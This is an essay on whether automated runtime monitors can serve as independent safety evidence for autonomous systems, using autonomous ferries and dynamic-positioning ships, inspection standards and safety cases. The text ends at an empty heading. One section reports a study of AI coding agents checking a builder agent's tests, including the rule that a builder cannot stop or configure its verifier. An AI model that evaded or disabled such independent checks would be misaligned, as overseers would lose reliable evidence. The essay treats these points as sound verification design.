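# Automated Monitoring as Independent Evidence for the Safety of Autonomous Systems

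## What does a human inspector provide, and what can a monitor provide?

In an independent inspection, people who do not work for a machine's maker examine the machine before it enters service and at intervals afterwards. In shipping, classification societies such as Norway's DNV do most of this work. They publish technical rules for ships and send surveyors aboard to check that ships meet them. A shipowner needs a certificate from this process before a national maritime authority will let the ship operate. Automated monitoring is a newer source of the same sort of information. Sensors and software collect data on a machine while it works, and other software analyses the data. Engineers have turned to it partly to save money and partly because a visiting inspector can tell little about an autonomous system by looking at it.

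*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that works out for itself how to achieve the goals people give it, with little human intervention and in surroundings nobody can fully predict. The paper treats an assembly-line robot as merely automated. Although the robot may run all day without help, engineers control its surroundings so tightly that they can predict every decision it will make.

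*The Importance of Assuring Algorithm-based Verification Agents* (Haugen, 2019) gives the example of an autonomous ferry that encounters a floating object on a coastal route. The ferry's software must tell whether the object is a canoe or a log, in every sea state, light and weather. It must not run over a canoe, but if the object is a log, it must choose between running over it and steering round it. The part of the software that tells the two apart may be a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote.

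Somebody has to show that such a ferry is safe enough before it carries passengers. Part of that work is verification, which NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), following IEEE Standard 1012, defines as "the process of providing objective evidence" that a system conforms to its requirements. The evidence may be test results, measurements, analyses or reviews. Haugen calls evidence objective if the process that produced it is impartial, meaning that it favours nobody who has put money, time or prestige into the system. Evidence can be objective in this sense and still be wrong, because an impartial test can miss a fault.

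Assurance is the wider effort to give people justified confidence in a system, and it includes the maker's track record and methods as well as verification. A safety case presents the reasons for that confidence as a structured argument. Its top claim might be that the ferry is safe enough to carry passengers on this route in daylight. Narrower claims support the top claim, and evidence supports the narrower claims. According to Haugen, classification societies do not use safety cases explicitly, but certification contains an implicit one, whose top claim is that the ship is safe and complies with the society's rules.

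### A surveyor aboard

Ships with dynamic positioning (DP) provide a good example of a surveyor's work. The US Coast Guard's *Introduction to Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2019) describes DP as a computer-controlled system that holds a vessel's position and heading without anchors or mooring lines. Computers use data on the ship's position, heading and wind to calculate the force needed to counteract wind and water, then command the thrusters to supply it. Ships use DP while drilling or while divers work below, so a loss of position can be catastrophic. Although DP relies heavily on software, it is hardly autonomous, since a trained operator sets the position and watches the displays.

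The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorts these systems into three classes. A class 1 ship may lose position after a single fault. A class 2 ship must hold position if any one active component fails, such as a generator or a thruster. A class 3 ship must also hold position if any one compartment is lost to fire or flooding. IMO's *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017) recommend a complete initial survey, a complete test at least every five years, and an annual survey within three months of the anniversary. At the annual survey, the ship must demonstrate that it still holds position after the single failures its class covers. Haugen adds that the five-year survey takes place in drydock, where vital equipment is taken apart and inspected by hand.

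DNV's *TechnipFMC in debut project for data-driven verification of DP systems* reports that the annual trial on the construction ship *Deep Star* consists of around 95 tests of propellers, thrusters, power distribution and other equipment. Traditionally, a surveyor or outside consultant spends several days aboard working through hundreds of pages of test documents.

During those days, the surveyor watches whether the ship holds its position or drifts when a thruster stops, and judges whether the result satisfies the rule. Walking round the ship, the surveyor can also notice things that no test sheet lists, such as a smell of hot insulation or a crew that has plainly never practised recovering from a blackout. If something is wrong, the surveyor can order a repair, and the order has force because the certificate depends on it. Under the IMO guidelines, correcting a defect that affects safety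 calls for a new survey and new tests, and the ship's DP document lapses if the owner makes significant alterations without official approval.

Finally, a human inspection makes someone accountable for the result. An authorised official signs the DP document, and the log of later surveys has columns for the signatures of the surveyor and the ship's master. IMO expects the state whose flag the ship flies to guarantee that the surveys are complete and effective, whoever carries them out. That state may let the ship's own company carry out annual surveys under a test programme the state has accepted, so the human inspections that monitors are compared with are not always independent.

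### Fixed dates and changing software

A calendar-based scheme sends an inspector at fixed intervals, whatever the condition of the equipment. This suits a propeller shaft, which wears gradually and shows marks as it does, so an engineer who knows roughly how fast it wears can choose an interval short enough to catch the wear. Software, as Haugen points out, does not wear out like that. It stays the same until somebody updates it, and then its behaviour may change suddenly. If the ferry's maker updated its obstacle recognition every week, an annual survey would examine one version in fifty-two.

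IMO recommends a survey after any significant alteration as well as on the anniversaries, which works while alterations are rare. With weekly updates, the authority would have to send someone every week or treat most updates as insignificant. In Haugen's account, checking an update also takes different skills and tools from judging a worn shaft. A system that keeps learning in service is even harder to inspect, because its behaviour shifts as new data arrive, without any update to report. Software that never changes can also go out of date when its surroundings change, as the ferry's recognition program might if a kayak club opened on the route.

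Under a condition-based scheme, the inspector comes when data from the equipment show a need. Haugen lists what owners hope to gain: fewer trips by surveyors, less time out of service, and less risk of damage from taking sound equipment apart and refitting it. For software the bigger gain is timeliness, since the data can show how a new version behaves from its first hour in use. But a fault that the monitor can't detect, or a fault in the monitor itself, won't prompt a visit, whereas an inspector on a fixed schedule comes whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

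Some current schemes fall between the two. Engine maker Everllence's *DNV launches a pilot project for remote digital classification surveys* describes a pilot in which engine sensors send data to DNV, whose algorithms estimate the engine's state. The annual inspection still takes place on schedule, but the surveyor arrives knowing where to look harder. DNV's *Dynamic Positioning (DP) Continuous* spreads the five-year test programme over the whole five years and lets owners run some component tests without a surveyor present. The tests still follow a schedule, and the scheme does not reduce the annual trial. IMCA, the marine contractors' trade association, has warned owners that testing a fixed percentage of the programme each year does not comply with the guidelines.

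### What monitors measure and what they do about it

Monitoring systems differ widely, and some are much harder to check than others. In a simple system, a sensor measures something directly, such as rust on a steel plate, and software raises a warning when the measurement passes a fixed limit. This is easy to check. Haugen contrasts it with a monitor that has to infer something no sensor can read, such as how safe a complex system is at a given moment, from many seemingly unrelated measurements. A neural network might make that inference, but a surveyor on an inspection tour would find it very difficult or impossible to confirm that it does so correctly.

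A runtime monitor is software that checks a system's behaviour, including the order and timing of its internal steps, against conditions that engineers have written down. DP ships of classes 2 and 3 already carry one, which IMO calls consequence analysis. It continuously calculates whether the ship would hold its position if the worst single failure happened now. It compares the thrust that would remain with the force and turning moment that the ship currently needs, and sounds an alarm if the remaining thrust is insufficient. An annual survey could not determine this, because the answer changes with the weather. On the ferry, a runtime monitor might check that the distance to any tracked object stays above a set minimum.

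Operators collect fleet data from many vessels over months, and analysts ashore later search the data for patterns that a single voyage would not reveal, for instance that ferries of one type misclassify canoes as floating logs mostly at dusk. DNV notes that people can revisit logged test data for as long as someone stores them, so analysts can also use old data to answer new questions. However, the fleet has to operate before it can produce any data. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To test that requirement statistically with real-world data, a company would have to run unverified vehicles for a long time.

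Some monitors only record or warn, while others intervene. A DP ship has both kinds. Its control system records alarms, and consequence analysis alerts an operator, who then has to stop the work. But if one of the redundant control computers fails, the system automatically transfers control to another. IMO says a person should make the switch to the separate backup system on a class 3 ship.

Detecting a problem is easier than deciding how to respond to it. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects when a vehicle's brakes slow it less than they should. Somebody still has to decide whether the vehicle should then brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether, and to design and verify that response. A monitor that can stop the ferry's engines could also cause a collision by halting the ferry in front of a tanker after a false alarm, so the monitor must be verified too.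 If a device that only records breaks down, the ferry is less well observed but no more dangerous. Haugen adds that when an outside body provides a monitor that can interfere with the controls, it becomes less clear what that body is responsible for and what the system's supplier is responsible for.

### Which functions a monitor can take over

Observation is the easiest of an inspector's tasks to hand to a monitor. Sensors cover the months between surveys, and software can log internal states that an inspector could not see. In the version of the annual trial that DNV first approved in 2022, the crew runs the tests when it suits the ship, a program from Kongsberg Maritime logs how the ship responds, and a surveyor ashore replays the data. But Aleks Karlsen, a dynamic positioning specialist at DNV, says that surveyors need more skill to interpret digital results without the physical checks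 that familiarise them with a vessel. He also warns of "drowning in data".

A monitor can take over part of the inspector's judging. Software can apply a numerical rule, such as the ferry's minimum distance, the same way every time. There is no such rule for judging whether the ferry handled a crowded harbour reasonably, and Leahy and colleagues observe that what people find obviously reasonable in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements.

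A human inspector's ability to notice problems that nobody specified is harder to replace. A runtime monitor checks conditions that someone thought of, but Leahy and colleagues count "unknown unknowns", circumstances that nobody anticipated during design, among the main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems. Programs that flag unfamiliar data help a little, but Leahy and colleagues think they do not work for detecting when a system's model of the world has stopped matching the world. Jon Rysst, a DNV director, says in Everllence's article that surveyors still have to board because "looking and feeling" identifies some things better than digital data alone. DNV and Everllence both have a commercial interest in remote surveys, which makes this admission more believable. Still, the human advantage is mostly with machinery. A surveyor can smell a hot bearing, but smell would not reveal that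 the ferry's software had begun to mistake canoes for logs.

A monitor can order a repair only if a rule gives it the authority. An owner who ignores an alarm faces no penalty unless a regulator or classification society has made the certificate depend on responding to it. A monitor also cannot be held accountable for the result, because it has no licence to lose and cannot face an inquiry. When a monitor replaces part of a survey, responsibility for that part moves to the people who built and configured the monitor and accepted its output.

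### Independence, and the roles of an outsider

People trust an inspector's findings partly because the inspector is independent of the maker. In an annex to standard 1012, IEEE (2005) divided this independence into three parts. Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in developing the system, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools. If they must share a tool with the developer, such as a costly simulator, they test it first, because an error in the tool could mask an error in the system. Managerial independence means that the verifiers belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report without asking the developer's permission. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls their budget, so the developer cannot cut funding for an unwelcome investigation. IEEE (2025) published a newer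 edition of the standard, and NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page of the agency's engineering handbook, uses the same three criteria.

Independence comes in degrees. IEEE graded five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation verifies | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified: the verifiers report to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
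| Integrated: a separate organisation works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal: the developer's own staff verify, preferably people outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's staff verify alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form where a software error could kill someone. Real organisations often don't fit neatly into one row. National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director. The office was therefore managerially independent of the Shuttle programme, but it drew part of its funding from that programme. The review also reports a drawback of separation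 from the US Air Force's experience, where findings reached developers later the further the verifiers were from daily development. A monitor that the ferry's maker writes and installs aboard delivers its findings at once but has little independence of any kind.

What the outsider does also matters. Haugen reserves the term verification organisation for a body that specifies the test procedures, carries out the tests with its own tools and follows up whatever fails. Such a body generates evidence, whereas an assessor judges evidence that others have generated and a witness watches others run the test. Haugen treats classification societies as verification organisations in some of their work, but in a DP trial the surveyor often does less. DNV says the surveyor normally witnesses the tests and collects the data. Once ashore, the surveyor instead assesses records that the crew and a logging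 program produced. The surveyor is as independent as before, but the evidence now comes from elsewhere. Haugen therefore argues that an algorithm that generates evidence is a verification agent and needs assurance of its own.

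## What makes an algorithm an independent verifier?

Engineers have used programs to test other programs for decades, but Haugen argues that people now depend on them more. A surveyor who plots thruster readings with software knows what the software does and could draw the plot by hand, but can neither redo nor follow the work behind a neural network's verdict. Haugen therefore calls such a program a verification agent, or "digital surveyor", rather than a tool.

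The label matters because people ask whether a tool works, but with a surveyor they also ask who the employer is, what training the surveyor has and which methods the surveyor uses. Haugen observes that anyone can look into these things for a human but not for an opaque program. He concludes that an agent's level of assurance should depend on its role in the verification and on how critical the system it watches is. On the ferry, a program that sorts alarms by time would need little assurance, while a monitor whose clean record lets the ferry skip a survey would need a great deal. That monitor would need more assurance on a ferry with 200 passengers than on one that carries gravel.

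The argument also applies to programs that run only in simulation. One of Haugen's examples is a genetic algorithm that searches for simulated situations in which to test the ferry's navigation software. It keeps the situations that bring the software closest to a wrong decision, varies and combines them, and repeats. The search can concentrate on the point in the collision regulations where a vessel's duty changes from holding its course to giving way. But people still decide how the program scores closeness to a mistake and which situations count as realistic. For example, Haugen notes that a designer might limit a canoe's speed to about 11 knots, based on the 200-metre world record, but a canoe with more paddlers could go faster. If the limit is too low, the test report will look just as thorough even though the search never tested faster canoes.

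### Three questions about evidence

Haugen judges an agent's evidence by three properties, which Hawkins and Kelly pose as questions in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*. They first ask whether a type of evidence can support the claim at all, and they recognise four types: testing, analysis, review and field experience. Data from a monitor on a working ferry count as field experience, which can reveal errors that occur but cannot guarantee that every relevant error has occurred.

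They then ask whether the particular evidence can support the claim, which depends on its relevance, assumptions, coverage and level of detail. A flawless month of ferry data would fail on relevance if it came from the previous software version, and on coverage if the ferry met no canoes that month.

Their last question is whether people can trust the item of evidence to deliver what it promises. To find weaknesses, Hawkins and Kelly go through everything that went into producing the evidence and ask what would happen if there were less of it, none of it, something extra or something different. For a functional test, less competent staff produce unreliable results. If the developers also test the software, the lack of independence undermines confidence. If the expected result is wrong, the software can pass without doing what it should. A ferry monitor has the same weakness, since its expected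 results may be labels marking which pictures show canoes. If the person who labelled the pictures mistook kayaks for logs, the monitor would record a serious mistake as a correct decision.

Haugen is mainly concerned with trust, and he sorts evidence by what people examine to get it. They get primary evidence from the system itself, by giving the ferry's software an input and observing the response or by examining a model of the system. Circumstantial evidence concerns how the maker developed the system, and includes records showing that the team followed a standard. People must infer from a sound process that the ferry is safe, and Haugen notes that some have questioned how strong this inference is. A monitor generates primary evidence about the ferry, while tests of the monitor generate a further class, which Haugen calls indirect primary evidence. He leaves open how far such evidence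 supports a claim about the ferry.

Hawkins and Kelly, whose terms differ from Haugen's, call evidence primary if it directly supports the safety claim, and backing if it shows how well the primary evidence does so. Tests of a monitor are backing evidence. They determine how much weight the monitor's record deserves, but they cannot show that the ferry is safe, because a perfect monitor on a dangerous ferry would accurately record the danger. A maker that presents a certificate for its monitor without the record has therefore provided almost no evidence about the ferry's safety.

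### What a developer can pass on to its monitor

Haugen cares who built the monitor because its builders' assumptions end up in it. People select the training data, label it, set the thresholds and decide which errors matter most. He compares a good monitor to a microscope, which gives a relatively objective view, and a bad one to toy binoculars with a picture inside, which show bright skies wherever a child points them.

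Some of these assumptions come from cognitive biases, which are errors built into how people think. Suppose the ferry maker's engineers believe that a low, dark shape in their fjord is nearly always driftwood. If the same engineers build the monitor, they will probably build that belief into it, and the monitor will miss the same kayak that the ferry misses. Haugen, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, thinks nobody can remove such biases from people.

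Societal bias comes from money, managers and loyalty to an organisation. A team under pressure to launch might set the alarm threshold so that alarms are rare. Haugen's example is SABRE, the booking system created by American Airlines. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified that the competitive reason for creating it was to give American's own flights preferential display. Haugen considers societal biases easier to constrain than cognitive ones because they are often more visible.

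Technical bias comes from shared tools and methods. If the maker uses one simulator to develop both the navigation software and the monitor, a mistake in how the simulator draws fog affects both. Haugen also counts shared algorithms as a source of technical bias, so two programs can have the same weakness because their builders chose the same kind of neural network.

The remedies differ more than Haugen's paper makes clear. Having another company build the monitor frees the monitor's team from the ferry maker's deadlines and managers. It may also bring different habits of thought, although Haugen lists shared culture and education among the things that can limit independence. But if the new company uses the same simulator or picture library, that dependence remains. In IEEE's terms, a monitor can have complete managerial and financial independence and still lack technical independence.

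### Two monitors for one ferry

Haugen borrows the terms "etic" and "emic" from the social sciences. An etic account describes people from outside, using general reference points, while an emic account uses the people's own concepts. Haugen calls an agent etic if an independent body builds and controls it, and emic if the system's own developer builds it.

Suppose a classification society builds a monitoring agent for the ferry. Its staff mount their own camera, collect and label their own pictures of canoes, and log every time their monitor and the ferry's software disagree about an object. The maker's belief about driftwood does not directly influence this monitor. The society also remains a verification organisation in Haugen's sense.

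If the maker builds the agent instead, it already has access to every signal on the ferry and knows what each one means. But the same staff may supply the labels and the beliefs behind them. Haugen also points out that the maker becomes the verification organisation because it now generates the primary evidence, while the society then assesses what the maker supplies.

Haugen prefers the agent built by an outsider but admits it has problems. Connecting a third party's program to a running safety-critical system might disturb that system, and he accepts that this uncertainty may be intolerable. The connection also makes it less clear where the outsider's responsibility ends and the supplier's begins. Haugen asks, without answering, whether a supplier might build its own safeguards less rigorously if an outsider's monitor were there as a backup. And a monitor that takes control when the ferry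 can't handle a situation is doing part of a human operator's job as well as a surveyor's.

Trade secrets are another obstacle. A monitor built by an outside party may need the ferry software's confidence that an object is a log, or access to a private communication channel, and the vendor may refuse. Haugen replies that classification societies, which write the rules as well as verify against them, could require every certified system to have a standard interface that any third party's monitor could plug into. The maker would then reveal certain signals without handing over its program. An interface that only let data out would also reduce the risk of interference, although the monitor could then only warn. Haugen has no comparable solution for blurred responsibility, beyond insisting that everyone define the agent's role clearly.

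Even with a standard interface, the outsider depends on the maker's software to report its own state correctly. The society's camera avoids that dependence for canoes, but no outside sensor can measure what the software was about to do.

An outside-built agent can also avoid interfering with the ferry by staying ashore and working in simulation. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* presents a DNV GL proposal to test navigation software with a digital twin, a computer model of the real ship, because real-life testing alone would not be enough. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes such a test of autonomous ship operations in the society's own Simulation Trust Center. However, a simulation contains only the situations its builders put in, so the monitor aboard is still needed.

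### Checking a monitor that the maker built

Where it is not feasible for an outside party to build the monitor, Haugen proposes that the maker build it and an independent party, such as a classification society, verify it. This is meant to reduce, or at least balance, the biases that the monitor shares with the ferry's software. He concedes that nobody can guarantee that such a monitor is correct, and thinks its reliability is as hard to quantify as a human's.

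Haugen's appendix summarises four frameworks for examining algorithms, which offer a starting point. Two come from Diakopoulos, who has written on how journalists can investigate algorithms. An examiner using these frameworks would ask how the maker collected and edited the training data, what thresholds separate classes, how many false alarms and misses the monitor produces, and when it is known to fail. The examiner might also read the source code, interview the designers, or experiment with the monitor to work out its rules. The answers would expose many assumptions, but Haugen does not say what results would be good enough, and an interview can reveal only what the designers know about their own biases.

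For monitors that follow written rules, *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) distinguishes validating that a monitor enforces the properties people intended from verifying that the compiled program does what the monitor's specification states. The paper presents CopilotVerifier, software that does the verification by producing a proof that the specification and the compiled program are equivalent. This proof is unusually strong indirect primary evidence because an assessor can audit it without relying on the maker's reputation.

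*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a simpler cross-check. Its authors recorded 18 simulated medical evacuation missions and ran the records through their own monitor and through MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. Both programs flagged the same six of 32 points in time. This is good evidence that the authors' monitor applies its rules correctly. But the authors also wrote the rules they gave to MonPoly, so the comparison would not have revealed a badly chosen rule.

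Neither method would help much with a canoe detector based on a neural network, because its maker has only examples and no complete written definition of a canoe to compare the program with. An outside examiner has to test such a monitor on new examples and judge whether those examples are good.

DNV's *Manning & Automation* lists a recommended practice for assuring data-driven algorithms and models. It also lists third-party verification of autonomy and remote control, which flag states request. DNV has also introduced a class framework for autonomous and remotely operated ships, meant to make them at least as safe as conventional ones. DNV has thus taken up the part of Haugen's programme that calls for an outsider to examine algorithms as well as machinery.

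### Does an outsider find more?

Haugen's paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. It explains how a developer's biases could affect a monitor, but not how often they do or how many more faults a monitor built by an outside party would catch. Haugen worked for a company that sells verification, and both his preferred arrangement and his fallback give classification societies a central role. This possible conflict of interest makes data more important, though it doesn't justify rejecting his reasoning, which anyone can check.

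In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) studied AI coding agents, which write software from a specification and then test their own work. They adapted IEEE's three parts of independence for these agents. For technical independence, the verifier must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files. For managerial independence, the process that runs the builder must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with a requirement that the verifier's objective not depend on the builder's success. On the ferry, this would mean that the navigation software could not switch off its monitor, and that nobody rewarded the monitor for uninterrupted voyages during training.

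In their experiment, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small online services and tests for them. A second copy of the same model, starting afresh, then wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and then after reading the code. Sion and April also gave the verifier's job to another company's model, GPT-5.5. They measured each set of tests on 46 faults planted in correct versions of the services and averaged the results over five runs:

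| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy of the same model, from the specification only | 90.6% |
| A fresh copy of the same model, from the specification and then the code | 95.4% |
| Another company's model, from the specification and then the code | 85.1% |

The result for the fresh copy supports Haugen's basic idea, because a verifier with the same abilities as the builder but a fresh start caught faults that the builder's tests missed. The builder's programs were correct, but its tests did not cover everything it got right. One service used a code to prevent duplicate payments. The builder correctly tied this code to the user but never tested that link, so its tests missed a planted fault that tied the code to a single login session instead.

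Even before it saw the code, the verifier in the experiment caught more planted faults than the builder's tests did, and its score rose further once it had the code. This bears on the objection that outsiders who build a monitoring agent know the system less well than its maker. A classification society could learn something useful about the ferry without the maker's secrets, and probably more with them. However, Sion and April had planned their main statistical test only for the verifier that eventually saw the code, so the result from the specification alone is more tentative.

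GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught fewer planted faults than the fresh copy of the builder's own model. This is evidence against assuming that a model from a different company is automatically a better verifier, but the comparison covers only two models. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing these tests, in which case its score reflects its ability rather than its independence.

The evidence is narrow in other ways. The builder and the fresh verifier with access to the code wrote tests that did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults. The verifier's tests did better on 11 and the builder's on one, so the evidence for the verifier's advantage comes from only 12 faults in three small programs. None of the programs controlled a machine, and the verifier wrote tests before release instead of monitoring a system in service.

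Outside verifiers also make mistakes. If Sion and April had used the fresh verifier's tests to decide what to release, those tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Most of the false alarms came from an error in the researchers' own test equipment, and after they corrected it the count fell to eight. The builder had noticed the problem first, rejecting complaints about its program because the verifier's tests were running without the inputs they needed. A ferry maker might likewise be the first to see that an outsider's camera was misaligned, so it should be able to answer the monitor's findings but not to suppress them.

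A monitor from a different maker may also share data or tools with the system it checks. The classification society and the ferry maker could license the same commercial picture library or start from the same ready-made neural network. Haugen's category of technical bias covers this case, and Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed programs failed in correlated ways. An assessor judging an outside-built monitor would therefore need to know what data, tools and methods went into it, as well as who built it.

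### How standards match independence to danger

Haugen wants assurance to rise with the agent's role and the system's criticality, but he provides no scale for either. Industrial standards already have scales for criticality and use them to set how much independence is required.

| Standard | How it ranks criticality | Independence at the low end | Independence at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
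| IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems | Safety integrity levels 1 to 4 | Level 1: an independent person assesses | Level 4: an independent organisation assesses |
| ISO 26262, for road vehicles | Automotive safety integrity levels A to D | Level A: no independent safety assessment required | Level D: an assessor from another department or organisation |
| DO-178C, for aircraft software | Software levels E to A | Level D: 2 of 26 objectives need independence | Level A: 30 of 71 objectives need independence |

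Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the IEC 61508 scale. At the middle levels, the choice between a person and a department, or between a department and an organisation, depends on the project's circumstances. Intertek (2026), a testing company, offers to serve as the independent organisation at level 3 and above. Omron (2025), a maker of automation equipment, cites a note in the standard that lets a firm use an internal organisation instead if its management and resources are separate from those of the main development.

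The IEC 61508 scale applies to assessors, not to whoever generates the evidence. In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, Lundteigen describes a typical assessment as interviews and spot checks of the main documents, done by one or two people who spend a few days preparing and a day or two visiting. So even the strictest level allows a monitor built by the maker, provided an outside organisation assesses it. This is closer to Haugen's fallback than to his preferred arrangement. Lundteigen adds that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence, partly because training data imply a specification without stating it. On that reading, neither the ferry's neural network nor a neural-network monitor could perform a safety function under the standard.

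ISO 26262 bases its levels on how severe an accident could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well people could control it. At level D, the assessor must be independent of the development department in management, resources and authority to release the product. DO-178C bases its levels on the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. Its definition of independence is less strict than Haugen's, since it only requires someone other than the author to check the work. That person can be a colleague, or a tool can do the checking instead.

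Aviation's rules for approving such tools come closest to Haugen's combined scale. He calls this guidance comprehensive but complains that it does not treat agency as a key concern. Yet the rules depend on both the software level and what a faulty tool could do. For the most critical software, a test tool that might miss an error faces stricter requirements if engineers use its results to justify skipping other checks. A monitor that replaces a survey is in much the same position. The aviation rules would still need extending, because they cover tools that people use during development, and their requirements do not depend on who built the tool.

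### The monitor as inspection equipment

ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, classifies these bodies by their independence. A new edition, published in March (ISO, 2026), replaces Types A, B and C with Type A and Type non-A. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation authority, a Type A body may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or similar competing items. It also may not belong to a company that does any of these things, or have ties that let such a company influence an inspection's outcome. A non-A body can be part of the maker's company if the company keeps inspection separate from its other work. In general, the same person must not both make and inspect an item. Inspection bodies have until March 2029 to switch to the new edition, according to INAB,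 Ireland's accreditation body.

Neither the ferry's maker nor a rival ferry maker could be a Type A inspector of the ferry. This removes obvious conflicts of interest but also excludes many of the people who know most about ferry software.

The new edition mentions artificial intelligence by name. An inspection body that uses it must ensure that the technology is suitable, protect the data and keep the software in working order. For human inspectors, the body must set competence requirements, arrange a period of supervised work and normally have someone observe them carrying out inspections. It must also ensure that their pay does not influence the results. An algorithm that takes over a surveyor's judgement thus faces the checks meant for equipment rather than those meant for inspectors, a mismatch that Haugen identified in 2019.

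The clause on technology does not restrict who builds the program either. A Type A body might therefore rely on the ferry maker's monitor and keep its Type A status, although Haugen would call the body an assessor for that part of the work. An accreditation authority could object that the maker can influence the inspection's outcome by controlling the monitor, which the Type A rules forbid. At least one of the equipment rules suits monitors well. A body that finds its equipment is defective must examine how the defect affected earlier inspections, so if a faulty monitor had been running on fifty ferries, the body would have to review the findings for all fifty.

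## How does monitoring data enter a safety argument?

An inspection body may use a monitor's data, but the data count towards a certificate only if they bear on a claim about the ferry. Suppose a log shows that the ferry's software reported 4,312 objects last month. An assessor can do little with that number without knowing how many objects there were and which claim it supports. Engineers use a safety case to connect the data to such claims.

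### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, observes that traditional standards focus on evidence and leave the claims and the argument largely unstated. A standard might require a particular software test without making clear whether passing it shows that the requirements were good or that the testing was thorough. A safety case makes the claims, argument and evidence explicit.

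Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe the Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used way of drawing a safety argument. Besides the claims and the evidence, the diagram records the context in which each claim holds and the assumptions behind it. One line of the ferry's safety case, with invented figures, might run like this:

- **Top claim:** The ferry is safe enough to carry passengers on this route in daylight.
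- **Subclaim:** The ferry avoids collisions with small craft.
- **Narrower subclaim:** The software detects canoes and kayaks within 200 metres, missing at most 20 in every 1,000.
- **Evidence:** In tests, the software missed 10 in every 1,000.
- **Assumption:** The test recordings resemble the craft, light and water that the ferry will meet.

The assumption may no longer be true in five years, even though the test result will still be correct. For example, a kayak club might open on the route with low, dark boats that never appeared in the recordings. The evidence would then support the claim less well.

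### Deriving monitors from the argument

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) object that engineers often monitor whatever data are available, or rely on their own judgement about what to watch. They propose that engineers instead work through the safety case, asking what could happen in service to undermine each claim, assumption or piece of evidence. The engineers record each answer as a challenge, together with the counter-evidence that would show the challenge to be true. For each item of counter-evidence, they then specify what to monitor, how to measure it and what value should trigger a response.

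Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give an example from a simplified safety case for a self-driving road vehicle. One claim in it is that the vehicle's object detection meets its safety requirement. Worse performance on the road than in tests would weaken this claim, so they would track how many pedestrians the software misses per 1,000 miles across the whole fleet. They set the trigger at 10% above the rate in tests. Their vehicle did comfortably better in tests than required, so the miss rate would reach the trigger while the vehicle still met the requirement.

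The same procedure gives the ferry a trigger of 11 missed craft per 1,000, well below the 20 that its requirement allows. The other rows of this table adapt more of the road vehicle's monitors:

| What could undermine the case | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses more small craft than it did in tests | Canoes and kayaks within 200 metres that the software did not report | More than 11 per 1,000 |
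| The route no longer resembles the test recordings | Light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera's images | Images outside the range of the recordings |
| The ferry differs from the one in the tests | Reports of changes to its sensors and processors | Any such report |
| The camera has gone out of adjustment | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| Different software is running | The version number | A version that nobody has approved |

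Some of these monitors need no sensor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also count procedures as run-time monitors, such as requiring someone at the repair yard to report a new camera. The first row is the hardest to put into practice. The software can't report a canoe it failed to notice, so counting misses requires a second source, such as people reviewing the recordings or a camera that an outside party has installed. The ferry would also need a great many encounters before anyone could distinguish 11 misses per 1,000 from 10.

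### After a trigger

The claim can still be true after a threshold is crossed. Suppose the ferry misses 14 craft per 1,000. It still meets its requirement, but the tests no longer predict how it performs, so the claim has lost some of its support. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy then want people to assess the impact. The assessors find every branch of the argument that refers to the trigger and look for a cause. If the camera's images have also moved outside the range of the test recordings, the assumption about the route has probably failed. The problem might also be confined to ferries in one harbour, or the engineers might have set the trigger wrongly.

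The assessors then either rebut the challenge or act on it. They might rebut it by showing that radar picked up every craft the camera missed, and they would add that reasoning to the safety case, where others can examine it. If they have no rebuttal, the operator might slow the ferry down, keep it away from the kayak club or withdraw the whole fleet. The top claim also changes. Until engineers fix the fault, it might be that the ferry is safe enough to carry passengers on this route in daylight at no more than six knots.

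A rebuttal based on an absence of significant incidents deserves suspicion. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest that such an absence could help to show that the risk is still tolerable. But Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, warn of "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety margins to improve performance and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. For example, a ferry company might let its ferries pass a little closer to canoes each month to keep to the timetable, and each month without an incident would seem to justify reducing the distance again.

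For road vehicles, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy mention fleet owners, manufacturers, independent service centres and private owners as possible collectors of the data. They want one responsible organisation to combine the data, but they do not require that organisation to be independent of the manufacturer.

### Certifying a system while it runs

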